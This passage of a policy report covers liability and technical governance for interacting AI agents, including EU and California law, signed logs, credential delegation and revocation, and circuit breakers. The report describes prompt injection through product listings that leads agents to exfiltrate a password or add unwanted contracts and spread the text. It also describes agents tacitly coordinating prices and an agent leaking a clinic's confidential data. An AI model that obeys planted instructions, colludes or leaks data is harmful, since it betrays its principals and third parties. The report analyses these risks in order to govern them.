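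The legal scholar Guido Calabresi was less concerned with blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. Suppose the duplicate refunds cost $36,000 each time and happen once every two years, an average of $18,000 a year. Any one of three precautions would prevent them.

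| Party | Precaution | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | Announces when it resends reports | $500 |
| Retailer | Checks each report against the warehouse's records | $6,000 |
| Payment operator | Investigates every second refund to the same card | $50,000 |

Under Calabresi's principle, the courier should bear the loss. If the law places the loss on the retailer, the retailer will spend $6,000 on checks unless it can pay the courier between $500 and $6,000 to send the warnings. If the law places it on the payment operator and no bargain is possible, the operator will accept $18,000 in losses rather than spend $50,000.

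The retailer and the courier already have a delivery contract, so they can probably agree on the cheapest precaution whichever of them the law holds liable first. A hotel can't bargain with the unknown owner of a guest's assistant. The law's choice of who pays therefore matters most where the agents have the least governance in common. But a court also has to know what each precaution costs, and the companies have reasons to exaggerate those costs.

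### Should responsibility follow control?

*Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, draws on interviews with experts at AI developers, companies that deploy agents, and research organisations. Developers wanted responsibility to sit "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which in practice means with the deploying company. They said they could see little of how customers used their models, and that contracts often prevented them from looking. Deploying companies argued that developers design the safeguards and determine how anyone can use an agent.

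Developers and deploying organisations each take the position that suits them. Both appeal to control, but developers mean control over the action, while deploying organisations mean control over the model. The principle that responsibility should follow control doesn't settle the argument until someone specifies which kind of control counts.

It seems unfair to punish a party that could not have acted, and doing so may prevent nothing. But if liability depended on what a company could see and stop, the law could reward companies for controlling less. The shoe retailer, for example, could reduce its liability by switching off its alarm. To prevent that, courts would have to ask what control a careful retailer would have had, which is close to what they already ask when they decide whether somebody was negligent.

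The alternative is to hold the deploying organisation liable regardless. Mohanty cites a Reserve Bank of India report on AI, which recommends that regulated firms "continue to remain liable for any loss suffered by customers". A customer who loses money because of a bank's agent then knows to claim against the bank and doesn't need to find out whose model caused the mistake. The bank chose the agent and profits from it, and it can insure against the loss or negotiate terms with its supplier.

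Being liable to the customer is harder on a small business that can't negotiate with a large supplier. One researcher told Mohanty that "the last person holding the bag should not automatically be held responsible". That is a good objection to leaving the whole loss with the bank or shop, but it doesn't justify making the customer trace the fault. The customer could claim from the business, which could then recover the money from whoever was better placed to prevent the failure. The business would need enough money to pay first and enough evidence to pursue the others.

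Holding the deploying organisation liable also doesn't settle disputes between two deploying organisations, such as the retailer and the courier might have. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the safeguards around it. The retailer and the courier could each name such a party and still have nobody who answered for what their agents did in combination. Holding the deploying organisation liable therefore seems right for claims by customers and other outsiders, while control is a better guide to how the companies should divide the loss afterwards.

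### The EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns most of its duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether a person can repay a loan.

Suppose a bank rents a lending agent. To check an applicant's income, the agent queries a second company's verification agent, which queries a third company's payroll agent. The applicant earns €2,400 every four weeks, which averages €2,600 a month. The payroll agent reports €2,400, the verification agent passes this on as monthly pay, and the bank rejects her because it requires €2,500 a month.

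Article 14 of the Act requires the lending agent's provider to design it so that people can oversee it and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the bank to assign this oversight to trained people with the authority to do it. The bank must also monitor the agent, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Together, these articles are meant to give whoever must oversee the lending agent the means to do so. They don't give the bank access to the payroll company's logs or a way to switch off that company's agent.

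Article 25 covers companies further up the supply chain. If the bank had adapted a general office agent to assess loans, the bank would have become the provider of a high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would then require the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and allowing access for testing. The original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a supplier could avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms.

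Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose AI system, model, tools or services the system uses. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This seems to cover the verification company. The payroll company is a harder case, because it deals only with the verification company, and the lending agent's provider may not know it exists. A written agreement is also hard to arrange if an agent chose the payroll service a second earlier. The 2026 regulation makes breaches of these duties punishable by fines.

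None of these articles binds the bank yet. The European Union has postponed the rules for uses such as credit and recruitment to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products must comply by 2 August 2028; the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. A lending agent already on the market in December 2027 will fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

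The duty to report failures has a different timetable. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, which the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents as a way to detect risks early. The consolidated timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 73 among the exceptions to the Act's general starting date, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see who must report now.

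The guidance is late too. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

Once Article 73 takes full effect, it may still not cover the bank's mistake. A serious incident must involve harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. The payroll error, which understates income by about 8%, could affect thousands of applicants without clearly meeting that definition.

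The reports also go to authorities rather than to the other companies involved. When one company developed both the system and its underlying model, its report generally goes to the EU's AI Office, which forwards it to a national authority. Other providers report to a national authority directly. If three companies each reported part of one failure, an official would have to notice that the reports described the same failure. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. That article is a closer fit for what happened at Hugging Face, but it does not require the developer to warn the company under attack.

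### The Product Liability Directive

The rejected applicant couldn't use the EU's revised rules on defective products, because they cover only injury, damage to property, the loss of private data, and the financial losses that result from these. A fictional case shows how the rules work. A homeowner's agent controls her garden watering. It consults a second company's gardening agent, which asks a third company's soil agent how much water the garden needs. The soil agent answers 700 litres, meaning per week, but the gardening agent takes this as a daily amount. The home agent then uses seven times as much water as the garden needs, and her cellar floods, ruining €9,000 of furniture.

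Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anybody was careless. The directive works through national laws and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so agents sold earlier generally remain under the old rules. Software counts as a product. A recital reproduced by Lexaris adds that this includes software used over the internet, and that providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers.

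A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component if the component became part of its product, or connected to it, within the "manufacturer's control". The directive defines this control in two ways:

- The manufacturer carries out the connection, supply or modification itself, or authorises or consents to another party doing so.
- The manufacturer can supply software updates or upgrades, either itself or through another party.

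The homeowner could argue that the home agent's maker authorised the connection in advance, since it designed the agent to find and consult other agents. The maker could reply that it allowed connections in general and never agreed to this one. The directive doesn't settle the question, and it is too new for a court to have ruled on it.

She could also argue that the home agent itself was defective. Courts judging whether a product is safe enough must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A watering agent that accepts any quantity from any source is arguably less safe than a buyer is entitled to expect.

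This legal idea of control differs from reach. The maker of the home agent may control the connection by having agreed to it, even if it can't observe or change the gardening agent. The second part of the definition is closer to having a lever. A maker that can still update its software normally can't escape liability by showing that a fault appeared after the sale or came from a missing safety update.

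The directive treats the parties differently.

| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Maker of the home agent | Liable if its agent was defective, or if a defective component was connected within its control |
| Maker of the gardening agent | Liable if its own agent was defective |
| Maker of the soil agent | Liable if its own agent was defective, though it may argue that it supplied only information, which is not a product |
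| Company that only uses a rented agent | Usually not liable, unless it presents the agent as its own or substantially modifies it |
| Hobbyist who shares a free tool | Outside the directive if the tool is open source and non-commercial |

If all three makers are liable, the homeowner can collect the full €9,000 from any of them. Suppose she collects it from the maker of the home agent, a court assigns each maker a third, and the soil company is bankrupt. The maker of the home agent can then recover €3,000 from the gardening company but may have to bear the other €6,000, which is its own share plus the soil company's, depending on how national law divides the shortfall. Its contracts can't limit what it owes her, so it has good reason to check who its agent deals with and whether they could pay.

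When nobody is liable or the liable companies can't pay, the directive lets countries compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. Such a scheme could make up for some of the harm even when no party could have prevented it.

However, the directive doesn't cover most of the business failures between agents. It protects people and excludes property used only for work, but the bakery is a company that lost sales. For the same reason, the shoe retailer and the hotel would have to rely on contracts and other national laws.

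### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers some of the companies that the directive leaves out. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not claim in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording isn't limited to consumers or physical damage, and "used" covers a business that rents its agent.

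The law removes one defence but does not create a new claim. Anyone who sues must still rely on another rule, such as the rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, which the California Legislature cites in its analysis of the bill.

If the cellar had flooded in Sacramento, none of the three companies could have used the defence that its agent had acted alone. But AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The maker of the home agent could blame the gardening company, which could blame the soil company for not stating the period.

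A company might also revive the excluded defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen these agents combining in this way, which is close to claiming that the agents did it themselves. The text doesn't show where a court would draw the line. But a company that lets its agent choose unfamiliar partners may struggle to convince a court that a bad choice was unforeseeable.

### Do existing doctrines break down?

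In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan argued that current laws assume a single agent, with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it to act. In her example, Company X's agent passes a task to Company Y's agent, which calls Company Z's. The interaction between the agents causes the harm, and no person chose that combination.

She considers three legal doctrines inadequate for this case. The component-parts doctrine covers liability when one company's part goes into another's product, and assumes that somebody selected fixed parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether Company X "assembled" a product from parts it never specified. She says *respondeat superior*, which makes employers answer for their employees, requires a principal who authorised the specific action. Joint liability lets a victim claim from several wrongdoers,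 but without a record of each handoff, the victim can hardly show which agent caused the harm and a court can't divide the fault.

Srinivasan sees the missing records as the central problem. She cites failures in automated trading and decentralised finance, which have shown that investigators can't rely on reconstructing events afterwards.

Parts of her argument about doctrine seem too strong. She objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But under the law's wording, every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI loses it. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached the same result without the new law.

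An employer can also be liable for acts it never authorised. If a delivery driver breaks company rules by speeding and hits a cyclist, the company usually has to pay because the driver was doing his job. An AI agent isn't an employee, so a court may not apply this rule. It could still decide that Company X was careless to let its agent rely on unknown agents without limits.

Courts have also dealt with missing evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could establish whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could. Under the European Union's directive, a court similarly presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. It must also presume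 a defect, a causal link or both where technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions, but the homeowner might win without a complete record of what the agents exchanged.

Courts have dealt with misunderstandings between businesses before. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and the buyer meant the one that sailed in October while the seller meant the one that sailed in December. The buyer did not have to pay for the December cargo. A court could treat the bakery and the mill's disagreement about "deadline" similarly, without deciding anything new about AI.

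This is a good answer to the claim that the doctrines break down, but records are still needed. The injured man won in *Summers* because both hunters had been careless, whereas the soil company might show that its agent followed its published specification. The directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence that a defendant has, so it doesn't help if nobody kept a log. The homeowner also has to identify a company before she can sue it.

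Srinivasan proposes three changes. Regulators would require a record of every handoff, including which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would have a verifiable identity linked to its developer. Legislators would decide how several developers share liability. One of her options is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. She notes that technical standards for much of the logging and identification already exist or are in development, but no law requires companies to use them.

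The first two changes would help even if courts kept every existing doctrine. They would do more to show who was involved than who was at fault, because the language models that Chen and colleagues tested usually named the wrong step even with a complete record.

The presumption against the coordinating agent's developer works for the flooded cellar. The maker of the home agent let it choose the gardening agent, and could have prevented the flood cheaply by limiting how much water it would use in a day. Calabresi's principle would probably place the cost on that maker too. The presumption doesn't help with the bakery and the mill, because neither company's agent coordinated the other. Both sides wrote "Friday" on the order form, and a court would have to decide from that form who bears the loss, unless the two companies had agreed on this beforehand.

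## Agreements and shared systems that extend reach

A court would have less trouble with the flour order if the bakery and the mill had agreed in advance what "Friday" meant and who would settle disputes about it. A company's reach ends where it needs another party's consent, but it can ask for that consent before anything goes wrong. The other party might agree to keep certain records, to suspend its agent on request, or to let a buyer cancel within two hours. Some of these promises need shared technology, such as a common log or a way to check an agent's credentials.

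### Finding out whose agent did what

To trace a failure, a company has to know that an agent was involved and whom it worked for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, ed., 2025) explains that services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, so investigators can't tell the two apart. The white paper, published by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, recommends giving each agent a credential that names both the agent and the person who gave it authority.

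An identifier helps an investigator trace a program only if somebody checked who owned it at registration. The Model Context Protocol let any program register itself with a server and receive an identifier automatically. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company.

Agents that work through a web browser are harder to identify. An AI browser fills in the insurer's claims form while logged in as the customer, so the insurer receives no separate credential for the agent. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would let the company running such an agent sign the agent's web requests. The insurer would then know which platform the agent came from, though not necessarily who it was working for.

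Labels that travel with data can show where a problem started. In the case of the malicious flour listing, suppose one bakery notices that its agent tried to send out a password. If software tags everything the agent reads with its origin and copies those tags to whatever the agent writes, the bakery can trace the attempt to the listing. The marketplace operator can then search for every order with the same tag, including orders from bakeries that noticed nothing. Reid and colleagues call this taint tracing, and it becomes less useful as agents mix sources, because a summary of 40 listings needs 40 tags.

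The operator still has to hear from the bakery. A contract can require participants to report suspected incidents and should specify whom to tell and how soon. A duty to warn within 24 hours would have cut at least 28 days from the 29 that OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the Medicare portal. But the two had no agreement that could have contained such a duty, and most victims of a break-in will be in the same position.

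The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets companies automatically warn each other when they disable an account or suspect that someone has stolen a credential. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies reduce an agent's access as soon as they receive such a warning.

### Joining the logs after an incident

Suppose again that the bakery ordered wheat flour and received rye. This time the bakery, the marketplace, the mill and the haulier share a log. Reid and colleagues propose building one from records that each participant signs. A common way to do it has four steps:

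1. The ordering system gives the order a number, 7041, and every later message about the order has to include it.
2. Each company records what its agent received, sent and did, and signs the record. Its software uses a secret key to add a mark that anyone can check but only the holder of the key can make.
3. Each company keeps its own records and sends the shared log a fingerprint of each one. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the record, and changing a single letter of the record changes the code.
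4. The log combines each new fingerprint with the previous one, so changing an old entry would change all the later ones. The companies regularly save the latest fingerprint, which would expose an operator that rewrote the log.

After the bakery complains, an investigator asks all four companies for their records of order 7041. She checks the signatures against a register of the companies' keys, recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the log. She then puts the records in order and checks that what one company sent matches what the next received.

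| Time | Signed by | Record for order 7041 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Bakery | Sent an order for 1 tonne of wheat flour |
| 09:00 | Marketplace | Received the order and passed it to the mill |
| 09:01 | Mill | Received an order for 1 tonne of wheat flour |
| 11:30 | Mill | Told the haulier to collect pallet 88, wheat flour |
| 13:10 | Haulier | Collected pallet 88, labelled as wheat flour |
| 16:45 | Bakery | Received pallet 88, containing rye flour |

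Every handoff matches, so the order apparently didn't change on the way, but the mill and the bakery have signed contradictory records. The mill's signature commits it to the claim that pallet 88 held wheat but doesn't prove it. The bakery's last record could be false too, so somebody has to check the flour itself.

A valid signature shows that someone used the mill's key, but that person could be a thief. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction will also sign its actions as usual. The mill could leave out an embarrassing record. The investigator would notice if another company's records mentioned the missing message, but not if the record concerned a step that only the mill could see. And if both agents had signed an order with the deadline "Friday", both signatures would be valid even though the agents had understood the deadline differently.

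Joining logs is easier if companies record the same things in the same way. Srinivasan points to conventions for this published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. But *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual's IETF draft and not an agreed standard, lists a portable record of delegated actions among the things no standard yet defines.

### Issuing, narrowing and revoking a credential

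A credential that its issuer can withdraw may stop a failure, whereas a log helps afterwards. Suppose a manager at an events company asks a planning agent to book 40 hotel rooms for a conference. The planning agent passes the search to a travel company's agent, which uses a third company's booking agent to reserve the rooms. The hotel needs to know that the booking agent's authority comes originally from the manager.

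Many proposals for this build on OAuth, a protocol that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. In January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggested extending OAuth to agents. South considers OAuth adequate when one company controls both the agent and the services it uses, but less so when agents work across companies. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OAuth could handle a chain like the one in this example.

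The planning agent first needs an identity. An issuing service checks, for example, where the agent is running and whether its software is the approved version, then gives the agent a credential tied to a secret key. The credential soon expires, and the service can repeat the checks before renewing it. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the language model must never have access to the credential, so that a hidden instruction can't make the model reveal it.

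The manager then logs in and approves the task. An authorisation server (software that grants permissions) issues a token that identifies her and the planning agent. The token also lists what the agent may do, which here is to book up to 40 rooms for at most $12,000.

To pass on the search, the planning agent requests a new token for the travel company's agent. The server refuses if the new permissions are wider than the old ones. Otherwise it adds a signed record of who delegated what to whom. The planning agent can also sign the record, so that it cannot later deny the delegation and the server cannot invent one. If the request seems risky, the server can pause and ask the manager. The travel company's agent then authorises the booking agent in the same way, but only for one hotel and up to $9,000. Liu and colleagues recommend a default limit of five such handoffs.

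When the booking agent contacts the hotel, the hotel's software checks the signatures and confirms that the chain has no missing link and that the permissions never grew. Because the companies use different authorisation servers, each server may check the earlier records and sign them again with its own key. The hotel then depends on the last server having checked them properly.

Suppose the manager cancels the conference. Under the draft, withdrawing her approval invalidates every token that came from it. If the planning agent withdraws only its delegation to the travel company, both agents further down the chain lose their authority. In practice, though, the hotel will keep accepting the booking agent's token until it learns of the change. The hotel could ask the issuing server about every request, but that would slow every booking. It could also subscribe to notices of revoked tokens,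 if the servers in the chain send them. Otherwise the hotel has to wait for the token to expire, which takes 5 to 15 minutes under the draft's recommendation.

Revocation is slowest where no central issuer exists. Some tokens let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting anyone, which suits agents that work together briefly across many companies. But the original issuer doesn't know who holds the copies or which services will have to check them, so it can't notify them of a revocation. South calls this problem "largely unsolved". The usual workaround is to make credentials expire quickly, but Reid and colleagues note that this works badly for long-running agents because they need new credentials so often.

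The delay matters when an agent works fast. If the shoe retailer revoked its refund agent's token and the payment operator kept accepting it for another 15 minutes, the agent could pay out a further $18,000. With a five-minute token, the loss would be at most $6,000. South suggests limiting the number of actions each token allows instead. A token valid for 100 refunds would cap the loss at $4,000 however long the revocation took, though a busy shop would have to renew it often.

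Revoking a token may not be enough after a serious failure. South warns that the agent can remain registered, which leaves a way to regain access. The company should also delete the agent's identity and have every connected service remove it.

The standards are still at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a project at NIST, the US standards agency, sees the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by companies. Liu and colleagues propose one, but their draft has no formal status. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is further along, since an IETF working group has adopted it and replaced it with its own version. The IETF's OAuth group also added agents that act for users to its remit in June 2026. But several dozen individual drafts now cover parts of the problem, and if large vendors choose different ones, companies may still be unable to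 check each other's agents.

### How the web revokes certificates

Revocation can be slow even with established issuers, as it can be for web certificates. A certificate assures a browser that it has reached the real owner of a web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates and can revoke them, for example if someone steals a website's secret key.

In July 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but overlooked the Google certificate, which stayed valid until late August. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt in September.

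Revoking certificates one at a time worked less well. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that could reveal websites' secret keys. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 87% of the vulnerable certificates were still unrevoked three weeks later. Browsers could also accept revoked certificates, because they commonly accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the server used to check its status. An attacker who controlled the connection could block that check.

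The industry has since relied more on expiry. In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 days in March 2026 and to 47 days in March 2029.

The comparison with agents fails in some important ways. A handful of browser makers could cut off DigiNotar for nearly everyone with a software update, but no small group controls the software that checks agents' credentials. A certificate also needs to confirm only a website's name, which may not change for years. An agent's credential has to show what the agent may do, for whom and through which intermediaries, and all of this can change within an hour. Even a 47-day limit would be far too long for an agent that makes 30 payments a minute.

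### Stopping another company's agent

A company that can't revoke the credential of another company's agent can still ask the owner to switch the agent off. A contract can require the owner to comply. For example, the courier might have to suspend its reporting agent within ten minutes of a notice from the retailer. The contract should say who may send a notice and give an address that somebody monitors even at weekends. It also needs a penalty for false notices, because otherwise a mill could send one to take a rival's agent offline on the busiest morning of the week. A false notice would do less damage if the suspension ended after an hour unless the marketplace operator confirmed it.

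A shared platform can limit agents' activity without waiting for a notice. It should apply the limit to all of a company's agents together, because under a cap of ten hotel rooms per agent, a company with 80 agents could still book 800 rooms. The platform can only do this if it knows who owns each agent, which is another reason to link agents to their owners.

A circuit breaker slows or pauses a whole population of agents when their combined activity passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues recommend several stages, from slowing agents to pausing the entire system. They also recommend keeping the thresholds for shared resources secret so that agents can't exploit them. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the late 1980s, but they publish their thresholds.

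### Trading halts since the Flash Crash

US exchanges had market-wide circuit breakers on 6 May 2010, but the Flash Crash didn't trigger them because the Dow Jones index fell only about 9% before recovering, and the first threshold was 10%. An automatic five-second pause in one heavily traded futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange seems to have helped more, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards. US exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at wildly unrealistic prices.

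Regulators then tightened the rules. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in certain large companies' shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, all US stock exchanges have had to stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time.

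Other halts have gone badly. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them after four trading days. Its thresholds of 5% and 7% were so close together that investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed at 7%. That rush supports the advice to keep thresholds secret, although honest companies then can't plan for a halt.

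Exchanges have advantages over operators of agent platforms. They can trace each order to a broker, and they can judge the state of the market largely from prices. Their regulator approves the rules for halts, and US courts generally protect them from damages claims over regulatory decisions. Agents do many kinds of work over many channels, so some might carry on by email if a platform paused them. Pausing agents could also do more harm than halting trading, because a company may not be able to leave a delivery half arranged, while an investor can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share.

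### Undoing a deal

Some agreements make mistakes easier to reverse. When both agents restate the terms before committing, their owners can also check those terms, and software can recheck the agents' spending limits.

The marketplace can then hold the order for a clearance period, during which either side can cancel. The best length depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose one flour order in 200 is wrong, a wrong order costs $2,000, and each hour of waiting costs $1 per order.

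| Clearance period | Mistakes caught in time | Average saving per order | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $5 | $2 | $3 |
| 6 hours | 70% | $7 | $6 | $1 |
| 24 hours | 80% | $8 | $24 | –$16 |

Two hours is the best of these options. A full day catches more mistakes but costs far more than it saves.

After the clearance period, each company has to reverse its own part of the order. The marketplace can return the payment and the haulier can cancel the truck, but the mill can't turn flour back into grain. The agreement can set a cancellation charge in advance, for example nothing before milling and 10% afterwards. The companies would then only need to establish when milling began, which the mill's signed records should show.

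Reid and colleagues recommend naming an arbitrator for the remaining disputes and agreeing what will count as evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can provide some of that evidence. As South describes it, the protocol records the customer's instruction in one signed "mandate" and the specific purchase in another. An arbitrator could compare the two to see whether the agent bought what the customer asked for. However, a ruling may come too late to prevent the immediate harm, such as a bakery having no flour the next day.

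### What the extra reach costs

Companies can measure the cost of delays, but they may overlook the information that their delegation records reveal. If the records list every spending limit, the hotel can see that the booking agent is allowed to spend $9,000 and that the manager approved $12,000. It then has little reason to offer the 40 rooms for $8,000. Liu and colleagues advise including only the information that each step needs. Ideally, the booking agent would prove that it is allowed to pay the quoted price without revealing its limit. Cryptographers have methods for this, but South considers adding them to existing identity systems a significant challenge.

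The shared log reveals less because it holds only fingerprints. But an outsider could guess a short record, such as a price, by computing the fingerprints of likely prices until one matched. Companies can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing its fingerprint.

Tracing agents also means tracing the people they work for. If a customer's assistant presents the same identity to a hotel, a pharmacy and an insurer, these companies could combine what they know about her. She could instead use a different pseudonym with each company, and the organisation that issues the pseudonyms could reveal her name only under a court order. But that organisation might then be able to see every service she used.

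Shared systems also give their operator more power. The flour marketplace's operator might now issue identities, keep the log, suspend sellers and choose the arbitrator. If it also sells flour, it could use any of these powers against a competitor. The mills can insist on keeping copies of the log and on an arbitrator who doesn't depend on the operator, but they would still rely on the operator's systems staying up. If agents need a new token every five minutes, a ten-minute outage in the system that issues them stops the whole market.

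An operator that stops other companies' agents also takes a legal risk, which may make it too reluctant to stop them. Suppose a pause costs the 300 bakeries a total of $12,000 but prevents $200,000 in losses if the alarm is genuine. Pausing is then worthwhile for the market as a whole if the chance of a genuine alarm is more than 6%. But if the bakeries can sue over a false alarm and not over a failure to act, the operator does better by waiting, even when the alarm is very likely genuine. The marketplace's terms can correct this by protecting an operator that acts reasonably from claims by the bakeries, though not from claims by outsiders, such as a café that didn't get its bread.

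### What nobody has built

Most of these measures depend on a contract or a shared platform, and agents on the open web may have neither. The hotel could still check an unknown agent's credential if a trusted issuer existed. Standards bodies can define the credential, but they don't usually check who owns an agent. NIST has made agent identity a research priority in the AI Agent Standards Initiative it announced in February 2026, according to Srinivasan, but that is still far from issuing credentials.

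Banks and payment networks are plausible candidates to issue credentials because they already verify their customers, though they have little reason to cover agents that never buy anything. Governments could issue them through their company registers, but this would leave out hobbyists and many foreign firms. The publicly funded standards body that Reid and colleagues suggest could cover more agents, if a government paid for it.

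Operators still have no forum for arranging a halt across platforms. To arrange one, they would have to agree on what counts as an emergency, whose alarm to accept and who may lift the halt.

Earlier security problems suggest how such a forum could start. In November 1988, the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. Within weeks, the US Defense Department funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Such a team can share warnings and coordinate repairs, but it can't make anyone stop a service. Certificate authorities and browser makers set up their own forum in 2005, which later held the vote on shorter certificate lifetimes. Its rules work because browser makers can reject certificates that break them.

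Among companies that deal with agents, large cloud providers, model developers and payment networks come closest to having that kind of power. They could refuse to serve a marketplace that ignored an agreed halt. But some of them also run their own agents and marketplaces, so they could use a halt against their competitors. A legislature would probably have to decide when these companies may order a halt and who compensates the businesses they stop by mistake.

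## A complete map for a procurement marketplace

A marketplace's operator already sets its terms, so it can adopt new rules without waiting for a legislature or a public identity service. Reid and colleagues describe a purchase in such a marketplace that goes wrong even though nobody attacks the system and neither agent tries to cheat.

A company that needs server hardware has a procurement agent negotiate with several suppliers' agents. A manager authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance stretches the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, the manager realises she meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

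Researchers have paid little attention to permissions that change while an agent is working. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permission but almost none to withdraw it while the agent ran.

### The marketplace before any changes

The two spending limits come from Reid and colleagues. The map below and all other details and numbers about the marketplace are illustrative.

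Suppose the buyer is an IT company that buys servers for its customers, including a medical clinic. Four sellers offer suitable servers. The buyer's agent exchanges messages with each seller's agent, which makes four links. The sellers' agents also watch each other's published prices, which makes six more links that carry no messages. Governance is federated because all five companies have accepted the operator's rules but have diverging interests. The developer of the buyer's language model and the payment provider also matter, although they run no agents here.

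A deal binds both companies as soon as their agents accept it. The payment provider pays the seller within an hour, and the seller ships the next morning. The buyer's accounts staff compare purchases with spending limits every Monday. The operator can read all messages and suspend any account, but it doesn't know the sellers' costs. Each company keeps its own log.

The map covers four failures:

- **Outdated limit:** the buyer's agent spends $20,000 after the manager has cut its limit to $10,000.
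- **Tacit price coordination:** the sellers' agents learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.
- **Spreading malicious instruction:** hidden text in a product listing makes agents add a $900 support contract to every order and repeat the text in their own messages.
- **Leaked customer data:** to justify an urgent delivery, the buyer's agent sends a seller the clinic's network plan and its staff's phone numbers.

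### The first map

Each cell names the party best placed to act. "Full" means this party passes the five-part test of signal, understanding, lever, authority and time, and can do the whole job alone. "Partial" means it can do only some of the job, needs help to do all of it, or can do all of it but too late to prevent some harm. "None" means no party on the map can do a useful part of the job.

| Failure | Detect | Contain | Remediate |
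|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated limit | Partial: buyer. It has the limit and the purchase record but compares them only on Mondays | Partial: buyer. It can stop its agent, but perhaps after several more purchases | Partial: operator. It can cancel a deal after a dispute, but the seller may have shipped |
| Tacit price coordination | Partial: operator. It sees prices move together but can't tell coordination from rising costs | Partial: operator. It can suspend sellers, but might suspend honest ones | None: nobody knows what the servers would have cost under competition |
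| Spreading malicious instruction | Partial: operator. It can search for repeated text but may miss reworded copies | Partial: operator. It can remove the listing but can't clean other companies' agents | Partial: operator. It can cancel support contracts one dispute at a time |
| Leaked customer data | None: nobody at the buyer checks outgoing messages, and the seller doesn't know that the details are confidential | Partial: buyer. It can stop its agent if the clinic complains, but can't stop the seller from using the details | None: the seller can delete its copy, but nobody can make its staff forget the details or prove that no other copy exists |

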